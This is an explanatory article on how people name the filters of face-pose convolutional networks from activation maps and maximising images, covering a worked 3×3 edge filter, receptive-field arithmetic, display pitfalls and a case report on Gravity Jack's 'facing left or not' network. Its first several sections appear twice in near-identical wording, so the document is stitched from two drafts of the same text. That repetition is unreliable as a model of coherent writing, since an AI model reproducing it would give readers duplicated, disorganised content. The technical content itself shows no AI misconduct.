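# Labelling the filters of a face-pose network from their activation maps

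## Face-pose networks, convolutional filters and activation maps

A face-pose network is a neural network that takes a photograph of a face and outputs the direction the head is pointing. Many of these networks process the pixels directly with convolutional layers. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small arrays of weights, and applies each filter at every position of its input. Training sets the weights automatically, adjusting them until the network's outputs match the known poses, so the finished network comes with no description of what each filter responds to. To describe the filters, people usually start by feeding in photographs and drawing each filter's responses as a picture. They then give the filter a visual role label, which is a name such as edge detector, colour detector or texture detector.

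### The task and the photographs

Some face-pose networks pick a direction from a short list, such as left, right, up or straight ahead. Others estimate angles in degrees: yaw for turning left or right, pitch for nodding, and roll for tilting towards a shoulder. Current methods are off by a few degrees. *STAG-Net* (Lindamulage, Mohottala and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean absolute error of 3.51° on BIWI, one of the field's test sets, after training on different data, and 2.39° when training and test images came from the same set but showed different people. The network takes the coordinates of facial landmarks, such as the tip of the nose and the corners of the eyes, instead of pixels, so it has no image filters to label, although several of the networks it is compared with do.

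The "true" angles are partly estimates. *Bengal-HP_RU* (2026), a set of photographs of Bengali people, takes its yaw, pitch and roll from the geometry of 478 landmarks that a program placed on each face, followed by a manual review of every image. Any error that remains carries over into plots of a filter's response against yaw.

The *CMU Face Images* set (UCI Machine Learning Repository, 1999) is much older and simpler, and labels head positions by direction instead of angle. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University donated its greyscale photographs of 20 people. Each person posed in every combination of four head positions (straight, left, right, up), four expressions (neutral, happy, sad, angry) and two eye states (open, or behind sunglasses), which makes 32 pictures per person and 640 in total. Camera faults spoiled 16, leaving 624. Each picture comes in three sizes: 128×120, 64×60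 and 32×30 pixels. "Left" means the subject's own left, so a face labelled "left" points to the right-hand side of the picture. Gravity Jack, a software company, used the set to train the small "facing left or not" network that it inspects in its blog series *Understanding Your Neural Network*.

Mitchell (1997) had already interpreted a network's weights by eye on these photographs in *Artificial Neural Networks*, a chapter of his textbook *Machine Learning*. He shrank each picture to 30×32 pixels and trained a network with only three hidden units and four outputs, one per direction. After training on 260 pictures, it classified 90% of a separate test set correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. The network had no convolution, and each hidden unit had one weight for every pixel, so Mitchell could print its weights as a picture the same shape as the photograph. In one of them he found positive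 weights where bright skin falls when a person turns to their right, and negative weights where dark hair falls. That unit fed strongly into the "right" output, which fits this reading. He started these weights at zero to make the pictures much easier to read, with no noticeable harm to accuracy. Similar choices, made to help the viewer, appear throughout the inspection of convolutional filters.

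### One filter, worked by hand

A convolutional filter is too small to print as a face. A common size is 3×3, nine weights in all. Here is one such filter, a 5×5 patch of an image with a dark left side and a brighter right side, and the result of applying the one to the other:

```
   patch             filter          result

0  0  9  9  9
0  0  9  9  9      -1  0  1        27  27   0
0  0  9  9  9      -1  0  1        27  27   0
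0  0  9  9  9      -1  0  1        27  27   0
0  0  9  9  9
```

The calculation starts at the top-left 3×3 corner of the patch, multiplying each filter weight by the pixel beneath it and adding the nine products. Each row there is 0, 0, 9, so it contributes (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 9) = 9, and the three rows total 27. One step to the right, the rows are 0, 9, 9, and the sum is again 27. After one more step they are 9, 9, 9, so the outer two products cancel and the sum is 0. The filter fits in three positions across and three down, so the 5×5 patch gives a 3×3 grid of sums, called the activation map or feature map.

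If dark and bright are swapped, so that every row of the patch is 9, 9, 0, 0, 0, the same sums give −27, −27, 0. Most networks then pass these values through an activation function, usually ReLU, which replaces x with max(0, x) and has no learned parameters (TU Delft lecture notes, 2023). After ReLU, the map for the reversed edge is all zeros. Turning the original patch on its side, so that the edge runs horizontally, also gives all zeros, because each row of pixels is uniform and the −1 and +1 cancel. The filter therefore responds to a vertical edge that goes from dark on the left to bright on the right, but not to the reversed or horizontal edge.

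Before ReLU, the layer adds one more learned number, the bias. Suppose it is −30. The sums of 27 fall to −3, ReLU turns them into zeros, and the edge vanishes from the map. A stronger edge, with a step of 20 in place of 9, gives 60 − 30 = 30 and survives. So the bias works as a threshold, and two filters with identical weights can produce quite different maps. For this reason the thing that people label is really the unit, meaning one filter together with its bias and activation function. (Programmers also call a unit a channel.)

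In mathematics, convolution flips the filter horizontally and vertically before the multiplication. *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that neural-network layers skip the flip, so the operation they carry out is technically cross-correlation. The difference does not affect training, because the network can learn the flipped weights if necessary, but it matters to someone who copies a filter into an image-processing program to see what it does. Flipping the filter above turns −1, 0, 1 into 1, 0, −1, and the dark-to-bright edge now gives −27.

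The same chapter gives an example of learning a filter from data. The filter has two weights, 1 and −1, and outputs 1 where white meets black, −1 where black meets white and 0 everywhere else. Training started from random weights, used only the input image and the desired map, and reached roughly 1.04 and −0.93 after ten updates. The training signal in a face-pose network is much less direct, because it consists of the pose alone, with no desired map for any filter.

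Filters beyond the first layer are harder to read because they take in all the activation maps of the previous layer instead of the photograph. Deep Learning with Python's *Interpreting what ConvNets learn* uses a cats-and-dogs network with 32 units in its first layer, and each filter in its second layer is a block of 3 × 3 × 32 = 288 weights. A viewer can learn very little from a printout of 288 weights that apply to other units' outputs, so it is more practical to look at activation maps.

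### How much of the picture one value covers

Many networks insert a pooling layer between convolutions. The usual kind, 2×2 max pooling, divides each activation map into blocks of four values and keeps the largest value in each block. This halves the map's width and height and discards the exact position of the strongest response within each block.

Pooling also widens the receptive field, the region of the input image that can affect one value in a map. For a first-layer 3×3 filter this is 3 pixels across. To follow it deeper, keep track of two numbers: the receptive field so far, and the distance in image pixels between neighbouring values in the current map. A layer whose window is k values wide adds (k − 1) times that distance. A 2×2 pooling layer then doubles the distance, because it moves two values at a time. Three 3×3 convolutions, with a pooling layer after each of the first two,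 work out like this:

| Layer | Window | Distance between input values | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 3×3 | 1 pixel | 1 + 2×1 = 3 |
| First pooling | 2×2 | 1 pixel | 3 + 1×1 = 4 |
| Second convolution | 3×3 | 2 pixels | 4 + 2×2 = 8 |
| Second pooling | 2×2 | 2 pixels | 8 + 1×2 = 10 |
| Third convolution | 3×3 | 4 pixels | 10 + 2×4 = 18 |

*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) condenses the procedure into one formula for a network of L layers, where $k_l$ is the window width of layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$ (how many values its window moves at each step):

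$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

For the five layers in the table this is 1 + 2 + 1 + 4 + 2 + 8 = 18.

The number limits which labels make sense. In a picture 128 pixels wide, 18 pixels is about a seventh of the width. A third-layer unit in such a network may respond to the line of a jaw or the rim of a pair of sunglasses, but it can't respond to a whole turned head, because no single value in its map depends on a whole head. Later layers combine the local evidence. If the same network is given a picture 32 pixels wide, 18 pixels is more than half the width, so the same architecture could support a quite different label.

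Even 18 is an overestimate. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the influence of the pixels follows a bell curve and that the effective receptive field is only a fraction of the theoretical one. A box drawn around the full receptive field therefore includes many pixels that hardly affect the response.

### From maps to names

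In outline, a researcher chooses some images, runs the network on each, and saves the output of every convolutional layer, one map per unit. The researcher then rescales the values to fit a screen's range, optionally colours them, and stretches each map to the size of the photograph to overlay it as a heatmap. Finally, the researcher compares a unit's maps across the images, decides what the bright places have in common, and names the unit accordingly.

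Deep Learning with Python gives code for the steps up to plotting the grid of coloured maps. Its first example uses a single picture of a cat. From the sixth map of the first layer, it concludes, with appropriate caution, that this channel "appears to encode a diagonal edge detector". It also warns that readers who train the same network will find different filters in that position, so a channel number identifies a filter only within one trained copy.

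Several display choices can change the impression an activation map gives to someone naming the filter, and rescaling is the one most likely to mislead. The book's code treats each map separately. It subtracts the map's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by 64, adds 128 and cuts off anything outside 0 to 255. The worked example's values of 27, 27, 0 become grey levels 173, 173, 37. A unit with responses a thousand times weaker, 0.027, 0.027, 0, produces the same grey levels. The two units therefore look like equally convincing edge detectors, although the second may contribute almost nothing to the layers that follow. The cut-off also hides differences, since everything more than about two standard deviations above the mean prints at full brightness. Using one scale for the whole layer fixes both problems but turns the weak maps nearly black. Printing each map's maximum beside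 it is easy and loses no information.

The book's plots use false colour, from dark purple through green to yellow, to show the size of the response. A map that is green around the eyes is therefore no evidence that the unit responds to green. A network for the CMU photographs has a single grey input channel, so it receives no information about hue, and a "colour detector" in it could detect brightness at most.

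Stretching an activation map over the photograph makes the map look more precise than it is. If the network in the table takes a 128×128 picture and adds no padding at the borders, its maps shrink to 126, 63, 61, 30 and then 28 values across. Stretched back to 128, each third-layer value covers a square between four and five pixels wide, and smooth interpolation blends the squares into blobs whose outlines the network never computed. The blobs are also slightly misplaced. The first value in the map depends on the first 18 pixels, so it should be centred near the ninth, but the stretched map draws it about seven pixels closer to the border. On a small face, that is enough to move a response from the cheek to the background.

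Some maps are zero everywhere, and the book's code leaves these at the darkest colour. A map might be blank for at least three reasons. The photograph may not contain the pattern, as with the reversed edge above. The pattern may be there but too faint to overcome the bias. Or the unit may be dead, stuck at zero for every input, which can happen when training takes steps that are too large. We cannot distinguish these cases from one photograph, and the label "this unit does nothing" needs as much support as any other.

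A unit's activation map can look normal even when the unit has little influence on the network's answer. In *Prediction Gradients for Feature Extraction and Analysis from Convolutional Neural Networks*, Lo, Cohen and Ding trained a small face-recognition network with 23 convolutional units to tell 15 people apart, and printed the units' maps for three faces. Three units seemed to detect hardly anything. Lo, Cohen and Ding then calculated how much the score for the correct person changes when each unit's output changes. Those three units scored low, but so did three others whose maps had looked normal. The calculation measures a unit's influence on the answer, not what the unit responds to.

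The number of images also matters, because a single photograph can fit several labels. If a unit's map lights up down one side of the head in a photograph of a dark-haired person against a pale wall, the unit might be responding to vertical edges, the border of hair and wall, the texture of hair, or something that appears only when a head turns. The CMU set is well suited to separating these possibilities because it has a complete grid of combinations. For each person, there are sixteen pairs of photographs that by design differ only in the sunglasses, and sets of four that differ only in pose. Mitchell notes that the background, the clothing and the position of the face also vary across the collection, so the control is imperfect. Still, a label that holds up across such pairs is better supported than one taken from a single photograph.

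### Maximising images

Activation maps are easily confused with maximising images, which often appear beside them. An activation map shows a unit's response to a given image. A maximising image is a synthetic image that a program has adjusted step by step until the chosen unit responds as strongly as possible. The "HappyMaps" in Gravity Jack's *How Useful is Feature Visualization?* are maximising images despite their name, since the company made them with a library function for this sort of optimisation.

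The method turns training around. In training, the images stay fixed and the weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. In the notation of *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (2022), the aim is to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; f(x) - \lambda R(x)$$

where x is the image, f(x) is the unit's response to it, R(x) is a penalty, known as a regulariser, for images with some unwanted property, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The program computes how the total would change with each pixel, moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats. For f(x), one can take the response at a single position or, more commonly, the average over the whole map. Deep Learning with Python takes the average without the border values, starts from faint random noise, makes 30 steps and uses no explicit penalty.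 For one unit of a large object-recognition network the result is a pattern of horizontal lines, which the book describes as "somewhat water-like or fur-like". That is one picture and already two candidate labels.

For a first-layer filter, the maximising image can be calculated directly. The response at one position, before the activation function, is w·x plus the bias, where w is the weights and x is the pixels beneath them. If R(x) is the sum of the squared pixel values, setting the derivative of w·x − λ(x·x) to zero gives x* = w / 2λ, which is the filter itself, scaled up or down. The maximising image for the filter in the worked example is therefore a small vertical edge, made up of a dark column, a grey one and a bright one. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) also reports regularised maximising images nearly identical to the filters. In such cases the optimisation adds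 little to a printout of the weights. It is more useful in deeper layers, where no such formula exists.

The regulariser also becomes much more important in deeper layers. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows that without one, the program tends to produce fine-grained noise that excites the unit strongly but resembles nothing in a photograph. Regularisers fall into three families. Some penalise rapid changes between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at each step. Some shift, rotate or scale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. Others train a separate model of natural images and keep the result close to it. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) lists five regularisers from earlier papers, from Gaussian blur to a comparison with patches of real images.

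Each of these regularisers influences what the picture shows. A penalty on rapid change suppresses noise, but it also suppresses sharp edges, which is a problem when testing whether the unit detects edges. A model of natural images gives the most realistic pictures but leaves it unclear which parts came from the unit and which from the model. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) argues that regularisation is already an interpretation, one that comes before the viewer's own and makes it possible. I think this is hard to dispute. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* notes that the result also depends heavily on the image from which the optimisation begins.

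## Face-pose networks, convolutional filters and activation maps

A face-pose network is a neural network that takes a photograph of a face and outputs the direction in which the head points. Many such networks process the pixels directly with convolutional layers. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small arrays of weights, and applies each filter at every position of its input. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the known poses, so the finished network comes without a description of what each filter responds to. To describe the filters, people usually start by feeding in photographs, drawing each filter's responses as a picture, and giving the filter a visual role label, such as edge detector, colour detector or texture detector.

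### The task and the photographs

Some face-pose networks pick a direction from a short list, such as left, right, up or straight ahead, while others give angles in degrees: yaw for turning left or right, pitch for nodding, and roll for tilting towards a shoulder. Current methods are off by a few degrees. In *STAG-Net*, Lindamulage, Mohottala and colleagues (2026) report a mean absolute error of 3.51° on BIWI, one of the field's test sets, after training on different data, and 2.39° when training and test images came from the same set but showed different people. Both figures exclude frames in which the software failed to find the face. Their network takes the coordinates of facial landmarks (points such as the tip of the nose) rather than pixels, so it has no image filters to label, but several of the networks they compare it with do.

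The "true" angles are partly estimates. *Bengal-HP_RU* (2026), a set of photographs of Bengali people, used a program to place 478 landmarks on each face, computed yaw, pitch and roll from their geometry, and followed this with a manual review of every image. Any remaining error carries over into plots of a filter's response against yaw.

A much older and simpler set labels head positions without using angles. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *CMU Face Images* (1999), donated by Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University, has 640 greyscale photographs of 20 people. Each person posed in every combination of four head positions (straight, left, right, up), four expressions (neutral, happy, sad, angry) and two eye states (open, or behind sunglasses), which makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 pictures per person. Each picture comes in three sizes (128×120, 64×60 and 32×30 pixels). Camera faults spoiled 16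 of the 640 photographs, leaving 624. "Left" means the subject's own left, so a face labelled "left" points to the right-hand side of the picture. Gravity Jack, a software company, trained its small "facing left or not" network on this set and inspects the network in *Understanding Your Neural Network*, part of a blog series.

Mitchell had already interpreted a network's weights by eye using these photographs. In *Artificial Neural Networks* (1997), a chapter of his textbook *Machine Learning*, he shrank each picture to 30×32 pixels and trained a network with only three hidden units and four outputs, one per direction. After training on 260 pictures, it classified 90% of a separate test set correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. The network had no convolution, and each hidden unit had one weight for every pixel, so Mitchell could print a unit's weights as a picture the same shape as the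 photograph. In one of these pictures, he found positive weights where bright skin falls when a person turns to their right, and negative weights where dark hair falls. That unit fed strongly into the "right" output, which was consistent with this interpretation. He started these weights at zero because this made the pictures much easier to read, and it did not noticeably reduce accuracy. Researchers who inspect convolutional filters often make similar choices to help the viewer.

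### One filter, worked by hand

A convolutional filter is too small to print as a face. A common size is 3×3, nine weights in all. Here is one such filter, a 5×5 patch of an image with a dark left side and a brighter right side, and the result of applying the one to the other:

```
   patch             filter          result

0  0  9  9  9
0  0  9  9  9      -1  0  1        27  27   0
0  0  9  9  9      -1  0  1        27  27   0
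0  0  9  9  9      -1  0  1        27  27   0
0  0  9  9  9
```

With the filter over the top-left 3×3 corner of the patch, we multiply each weight by the pixel beneath it and add the nine products. Every row of that corner is 0, 0, 9, so each row contributes (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 9) = 9, and the three rows make 27. One step to the right, the rows are 0, 9, 9, and the sum is again 27. After one more step they are 9, 9, 9, the outer two products cancel, and the sum is 0. The filter fits in three positions across and three down, so the 5×5 patch gives a 3×3 grid of sums, called the activation map or feature map.

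If dark and bright are swapped, so that every row of the patch reads 9, 9, 0, 0, 0, the same sums give −27, −27, 0. Most networks then apply an activation function, usually ReLU, which replaces x with max(0, x). Lecture notes from TU Delft (2023) class ReLU among the layers with no learned parameters. After ReLU, the map for the reversed edge is all zeros. Turning the original patch on its side, so that the edge runs horizontally, also gives all zeros, because each row of pixels is uniform and the −1 and +1 cancel. Of these three edges, the filter responds only to the vertical one that goes from dark to bright, left to right.

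Before ReLU, the layer adds one more learned number, the bias. Suppose it is −30. The sums of 27 fall to −3, ReLU turns them into zeros, and the edge vanishes from the map. A stronger edge, with a step of 20 in place of 9, gives 60 − 30 = 30 and survives. So the bias works as a threshold, and two filters with identical weights can produce quite different maps. For this reason the thing that people label is really the unit, meaning one filter together with its bias and activation function. (Programmers also call a unit a channel.)

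In mathematics, convolution flips the filter horizontally and vertically before the multiplication. Neural-network layers skip the flip, so their operation is strictly a cross-correlation, as *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains. The difference does not affect training, because the network learns the flipped weights if it needs them, but it matters to anyone who copies a filter into an image-processing program to see what it does. Flipping the filter above turns −1, 0, 1 into 1, 0, −1, and the dark-to-bright edge now gives −27.

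The same chapter shows how training can produce a filter. The target filter has two weights, 1 and −1, and outputs 1 where white meets black, −1 where black meets white and 0 everywhere else. Training started from random weights, used only the input image and the desired map, and reached roughly 1.04 and −0.93 after ten updates. The training signal in a face-pose network is much less direct, because it consists of the pose alone, with no desired map for any filter.

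Filters beyond the first layer are harder to read because their input is all the activation maps of the previous layer rather than the photograph. Deep Learning with Python's *Interpreting what ConvNets learn* uses a cats-and-dogs network with 32 units in its first layer, so each 3 × 3 filter in its second layer has 3 × 3 × 32 = 288 weights. Printing these weights is of little use to a viewer because they apply to other units' outputs, which is the practical reason for looking at activation maps instead.

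### How much of the picture one value covers

Many networks insert a pooling layer between convolutions. A common kind, 2×2 max pooling, divides each activation map into 2×2 blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. This halves the map's width and height and discards the position of the strongest response within each block.

Pooling also widens the receptive field, the region of the input image that can affect one value in a map. For a first-layer 3×3 filter this is 3 pixels across. To follow it deeper, keep track of two numbers: the receptive field so far, and the distance in image pixels between neighbouring values in the current map. A layer whose window is k values wide adds (k − 1) times that distance. A 2×2 pooling layer then doubles the distance, because it moves two values at a time. Three 3×3 convolutions, with a pooling layer after each of the first two, work out like this:

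| Layer | Window | Distance between input values | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 3×3 | 1 pixel | 1 + 2×1 = 3 |
| First pooling | 2×2 | 1 pixel | 3 + 1×1 = 4 |
| Second convolution | 3×3 | 2 pixels | 4 + 2×2 = 8 |
| Second pooling | 2×2 | 2 pixels | 8 + 1×2 = 10 |
| Third convolution | 3×3 | 4 pixels | 10 + 2×4 = 18 |

*Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) condenses the procedure into one formula for a network of L layers, where $k_l$ is the window width of layer $l$ and $s_i$ is the stride of layer $i$ (how many values its window moves at each step):

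$$r_0 = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

For the five layers in the table this is 1 + 2 + 1 + 4 + 2 + 8 = 18.

Each value in a third-layer map of such a network depends on a patch of the picture only 18 pixels wide, which limits what a label can sensibly be. In a picture 128 pixels wide, that patch is about a seventh of the width. A third-layer unit may respond to the line of a jaw or the rim of a pair of sunglasses, but it can't respond to a whole head that fills much of the frame. Later layers combine the local evidence. In a picture 32 pixels wide, 18 pixels is more than half the width, so the same architecture could support a quite different label.

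Even 18 is larger than the region that mainly determines the response. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the influence of the pixels follows a bell curve and that the effective region is only a fraction of the theoretical one. A box around the full receptive field therefore includes many pixels that hardly affect the response.

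### From maps to names

In outline, a researcher chooses some images, runs the network on each, and saves the output of every convolutional layer, one map per unit. They rescale the values to a displayable range, perhaps colour them, and stretch each map to the size of the photograph to overlay it as a heatmap. The researcher then compares a unit's maps across the images, decides what the bright areas have in common, and names the unit.

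Deep Learning with Python gives code for the steps up to plotting a grid of coloured activation maps. Its first example uses a single picture of a cat. From one first-layer map, the book says that the sixth channel appears to detect diagonal edges, and it is right to hedge. It also warns that readers who train the same network may find a different filter in that position, so a channel number identifies a filter only within one trained copy of the network.

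Several choices about how to display an activation map can change the impression a filter gives, and rescaling is perhaps the easiest to overlook. The book's code treats every map separately. It subtracts the map's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by 64, adds 128 and cuts off anything outside 0 to 255. The values 27, 27, 0 from the worked example become grey levels 173, 173, 37, but so do the values 0.027, 0.027, 0 from a unit whose responses are a thousand times weaker. The two units look equally like edge detectors on the screen, although the second may contribute almost nothing to the layers that follow. The cut-off also hides differences, since everything more than about two standard deviations above the mean prints at full brightness. Using one scale for the whole layer keeps strong and weak units distinct but turns the weak maps nearly black. Printing each map's maximum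 beside it takes little effort and loses no information.

A simpler confusion is to read the false colours in the book's plots as the colours a unit responds to. The plots show the size of the response on a palette that runs from dark purple through green to yellow, so a map that is green around the eyes is no evidence that the unit responds to green. With the CMU photographs, the network has a single grey input channel and no information about hue, so a "colour detector" in it could detect at most brightness.

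Stretching a map over the photograph makes it look more precise than it is. If the network in the table takes a 128×128 picture and adds no padding at the borders, its maps shrink to 126, 63, 61, 30 and finally 28 values across. Stretched back to 128, each third-layer value covers a square between four and five pixels wide, and smooth interpolation blends the squares into soft blobs with outlines that the network never computed. The blobs are also slightly misplaced. The first value in the map depends on the first 18 pixels, so it should be centred around the ninth, but the stretched map draws it about seven pixels closer to the border. On a small face, that is enough to move a response from the cheek to the background.

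Some maps are zero everywhere, and the book's code leaves these at the darkest colour. A blank map can mean that the photograph does not contain the pattern, as with the reversed edge above. The pattern may also be present but too faint to overcome the bias. Or the unit may be dead, meaning it outputs zero for every input, which can happen when training takes steps that are too large. One photograph is not enough to distinguish these cases, so the label "this unit does nothing" needs as much support as any other.

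A unit with an active-looking map is not necessarily useful to the network. In *Prediction Gradients for Feature Extraction and Analysis from Convolutional Neural Networks*, Lo, Cohen and Ding trained a small face-recognition network with 23 convolutional units to tell 15 people apart, and printed the units' maps for three faces. Three units seemed to detect hardly anything. Rather than rely on the maps, they calculated how much the score for the correct person changes when each unit's output changes. Those three units had little effect on the score, but neither did three others whose maps had shown no obvious sign of this. The calculation measures a unit's influence on the answer, not what the unit responds to.

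The number of images also matters. In a single photograph of a dark-haired person in front of a pale wall, a unit's map might light up down one side of the head. The unit might be responding to vertical edges, to the border between hair and wall, to the texture of hair, or to something that appears only when a head turns, and all four labels fit the photograph. The CMU set is well suited to separating them because it has a complete grid of combinations. Camera faults aside, each person has sixteen pairs of photographs that differ by design only in the sunglasses, and eight sets of four that differ only in pose. The control isn't perfect, since Mitchell notes that the background, the clothing and the position of the face also vary across the collection. Still, a label that holds up across such pairs has passed a test that a label based on a single photograph hasn't faced.

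### Maximising images

People easily confuse activation maps with maximising images, which often appear beside them. An activation map shows a unit's response to a given image, while a maximising image is a synthetic image that a program has adjusted step by step until it activates a chosen unit as strongly as possible. The "HappyMaps" in Gravity Jack's *How Useful is Feature Visualization?* are maximising images despite their name, since the company made them with a library function for this kind of optimisation.

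The method turns training around. In training, the images stay fixed and the weights change. Here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. In the notation of *Feature visualization for convolutional neural network models trained on neuroimaging data* (2022), the aim is to find

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \left[ f(x) - \lambda R(x) \right]$$

where x is the image, f(x) is the unit's response to it, R(x) is a penalty, known as a regulariser, for images with some unwanted property, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The program computes how the total would change with each pixel, moves all the pixels a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats. For f(x), one can take the response at a single position or the average over the whole map. Deep Learning with Python takes the average without the border values, starts from faint random noise, makes 30 steps and uses no explicit penalty.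 For one unit of a large object-recognition network the result is a pattern of horizontal lines, which the book describes as "somewhat water-like or fur-like". That is one picture and already two candidate labels.

The maximising image for a first-layer filter follows from a line of algebra. Before the activation function, the response at one position is w·x plus the bias, where w is the weights and x is the pixels beneath them. Let R(x) be the sum of the squared pixel values. Setting the derivative of w·x − λ(x·x) to zero gives x* = w / 2λ, which is the filter itself, rescaled. The maximising image for the filter in the worked example is thus a small vertical edge made up of a dark column, a grey one and a bright one. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) likewise describes regularised maximising images that are nearly the same as the filters. In such cases the optimisation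 shows little that the weights don't already show. It is more useful in deeper layers, where no such formula exists.

In deeper layers, the regulariser also begins to matter a great deal. *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows that without one, the program tends to produce fine-grained noise that excites the unit strongly but resembles nothing in a photograph. Some regularisers penalise rapid changes between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at each step. Others shift, rotate or scale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The most elaborate train a separate model of natural images and keep the result close to it. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) lists five regularisers from earlier papers, from Gaussian blur to a comparison with patches of real images.

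Each form of regularisation biases the resulting image. A penalty on rapid change suppresses noise, but it also suppresses sharp edges, which is a problem when testing whether the unit detects edges. A model of natural images gives the most realistic pictures but leaves it unclear which parts came from the unit and which from the model. *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) treats regularisation as an interpretation in its own right, one that comes before the viewer's and makes it possible, which is hard to dispute. The result also depends heavily on the image from which the optimisation begins, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*.

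A single maximising image may also show only part of what excites a unit. One such image in *Feature Visualization* has eyes and downward curves and looks like the top of a dog's head. When the program had to produce several different images for the same unit, some had no eyes and one curved upwards, so the interpretation changed from "dog head" to "fur texture". The photographs that excited the unit were broadly consistent with this. One showed a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

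### What a label claims

The label "vertical-edge detector" means that a unit responds to vertical edges and to little else. Activation maps can provide good evidence that the unit responds to vertical edges. They provide much weaker evidence that it responds to little else, because a set of photographs includes only some of the things that might activate it.

Even the nine-weight filter from the worked example fails the second half. A single bright pixel of value 27 on a black background, placed under one of the +1 weights, gives a sum of 27, the same as the edge. A diagonal edge with the same step of 9 gives 18. In a face photograph the bright pixel might be a glint on sunglasses, and someone who had looked only at faces without glasses would have no reason to suspect that the filter responds to it. There is also no agreed point at which a response stops being "little", so 18 against 27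 might count as a failure of the label or as ordinary tolerance, depending on how one measures selectivity.

A verbal label can also be too coarse to describe exactly what a unit does. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes several units in GoogLeNet, an image-classification network, that all seem to respond to floppy ears, but to slightly different degrees of droop, different lengths and different surroundings. The label "floppy-ear detector" fits all of these units, so it does not distinguish between them. Even an accurate label of this kind does not describe how the rest of the network uses the unit's response. A unit can be correctly labelled a "vertical-edge detector" and still have no effect on the pose that the network outputs.

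## Case reports: naming filters by looking at them

Detailed accounts of people naming the filters of a face-pose network are rare, and one of the fullest is a company's blog. Gravity Jack trained its "facing left or not" network on the CMU photographs, made pictures for its units, suggested names for many of them, and then changed the network in six ways to see how the pictures and test results changed. The posts are first-hand and include the code, but they were not peer reviewed. The pictures are the company's HappyMaps, which are maximising images rather than activation maps, so they do not show how a unit responds to an actual photograph of a face.

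### The network and its test results

Gravity Jack used every photograph in all three of its sizes, stretched them to 128×128 pixels, and loaded them in greyscale, so the network has no information about hue. The network begins with three convolutional layers, with a max-pooling layer after each of the first two. If the filters are 3×3 and the pooling is 2×2, this layout matches the receptive-field table above. Two dense layers follow, in which every unit takes input from every output of the previous layer. A dropout layer then switches off random units during training to reduce memorising of the training images. The last layer has two units, one for "not left" and one for "left". A softmax function turns their values into probabilities, and the network's answer is the label with the larger probability.

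After ten passes through 1,685 training images, the network correctly classified 186 of another 187 (99.5%). The company had picked these 187 at random from the whole collection. About a quarter of the photographs show a face turned left, so always answering "not left" would score about 75%.

The 99.5% is probably much too high. This is an inference from the published counts, not something that Gravity Jack states. The training and test images add up to 1,872, exactly three times the 624 usable photographs in the CMU set. In the file names that the UCI Machine Learning Repository documents, the last element is the scale, so each photograph exists as three files. A random split of the files can put one copy in the test set and another in the training set. Each test image has two such copies among the other 1,871 files, and the chance that both also landed in the test set is (186/1871) × (185/1870),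 or about 1%. With a random split, then, about 99% of the test images would have at least one rescaled copy in the training set. Even without the copies, the same 20 people would appear on both sides of the split, so the test would be weak evidence of how well the network handles a stranger's face.

The company later tested strangers. It filmed three employees, Sarah, Gilbert and Ryan, after telling them to look up, left and right. It then cut the videos into frames, cropped the frames to 128×128 and labelled each one by hand.

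| Person | Images | Correct | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah | 361 | 350 (97.0%) | 5 | 6 |
| Gilbert | 375 | 325 (86.7%) | 0 | 50 |
| Ryan | 559 | 468 (83.7%) | 20 | 71 |

A false positive here is an image that the network wrongly called "left", and a false negative is a left-facing image that it missed. Gilbert's accuracy was 87%, but the network missed all 50 left-facing images in his set. A program that always answers "not left" would get the other 325 right and score the same 86.7%.

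Ryan's result is even worse. Gravity Jack describes his false negatives as all the images in which he looks to his left. If so, always giving the same answer would score 488 out of 559, or 87.3%, and beat the network, which also raised 20 false alarms, some of them on images of Ryan looking to his right. Sarah is the only person for whom the network did what its name suggests. Neighbouring video frames are also nearly identical, so the 1,295 images are closer to three test cases than to 1,295.

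The company was rather pleased with these failures, because it hoped that pictures of the units would explain them.

### The labels, layer by layer

Gravity Jack made the pictures with keras-vis, a software library that starts from random static and applies two regularisers. One penalises large pixel values, and changing its weight made no significant difference. The other, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. The company found total variation crucial and tried weights for it from 0.00001 to 1,000. The pictures for filters tended to look good at 0.001 or 0.01, while those for units in the dense layers needed a weight of 10.

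The company described several kinds of picture from the first convolutional layer. Some showed wavy lines, and the company took these units for edge detectors because the pictures resembled ones Google published for its own object-recognition network. Some were bright all over, and the company wondered whether these units detected ambient light or responded to anything. Others looked like static at every weight it tried. About half of the layer's units produced no recognisable pattern. At some weights they produced graceful curves on a blue background, which suggested a curve detector, but the curves changed each time the company ran the program.

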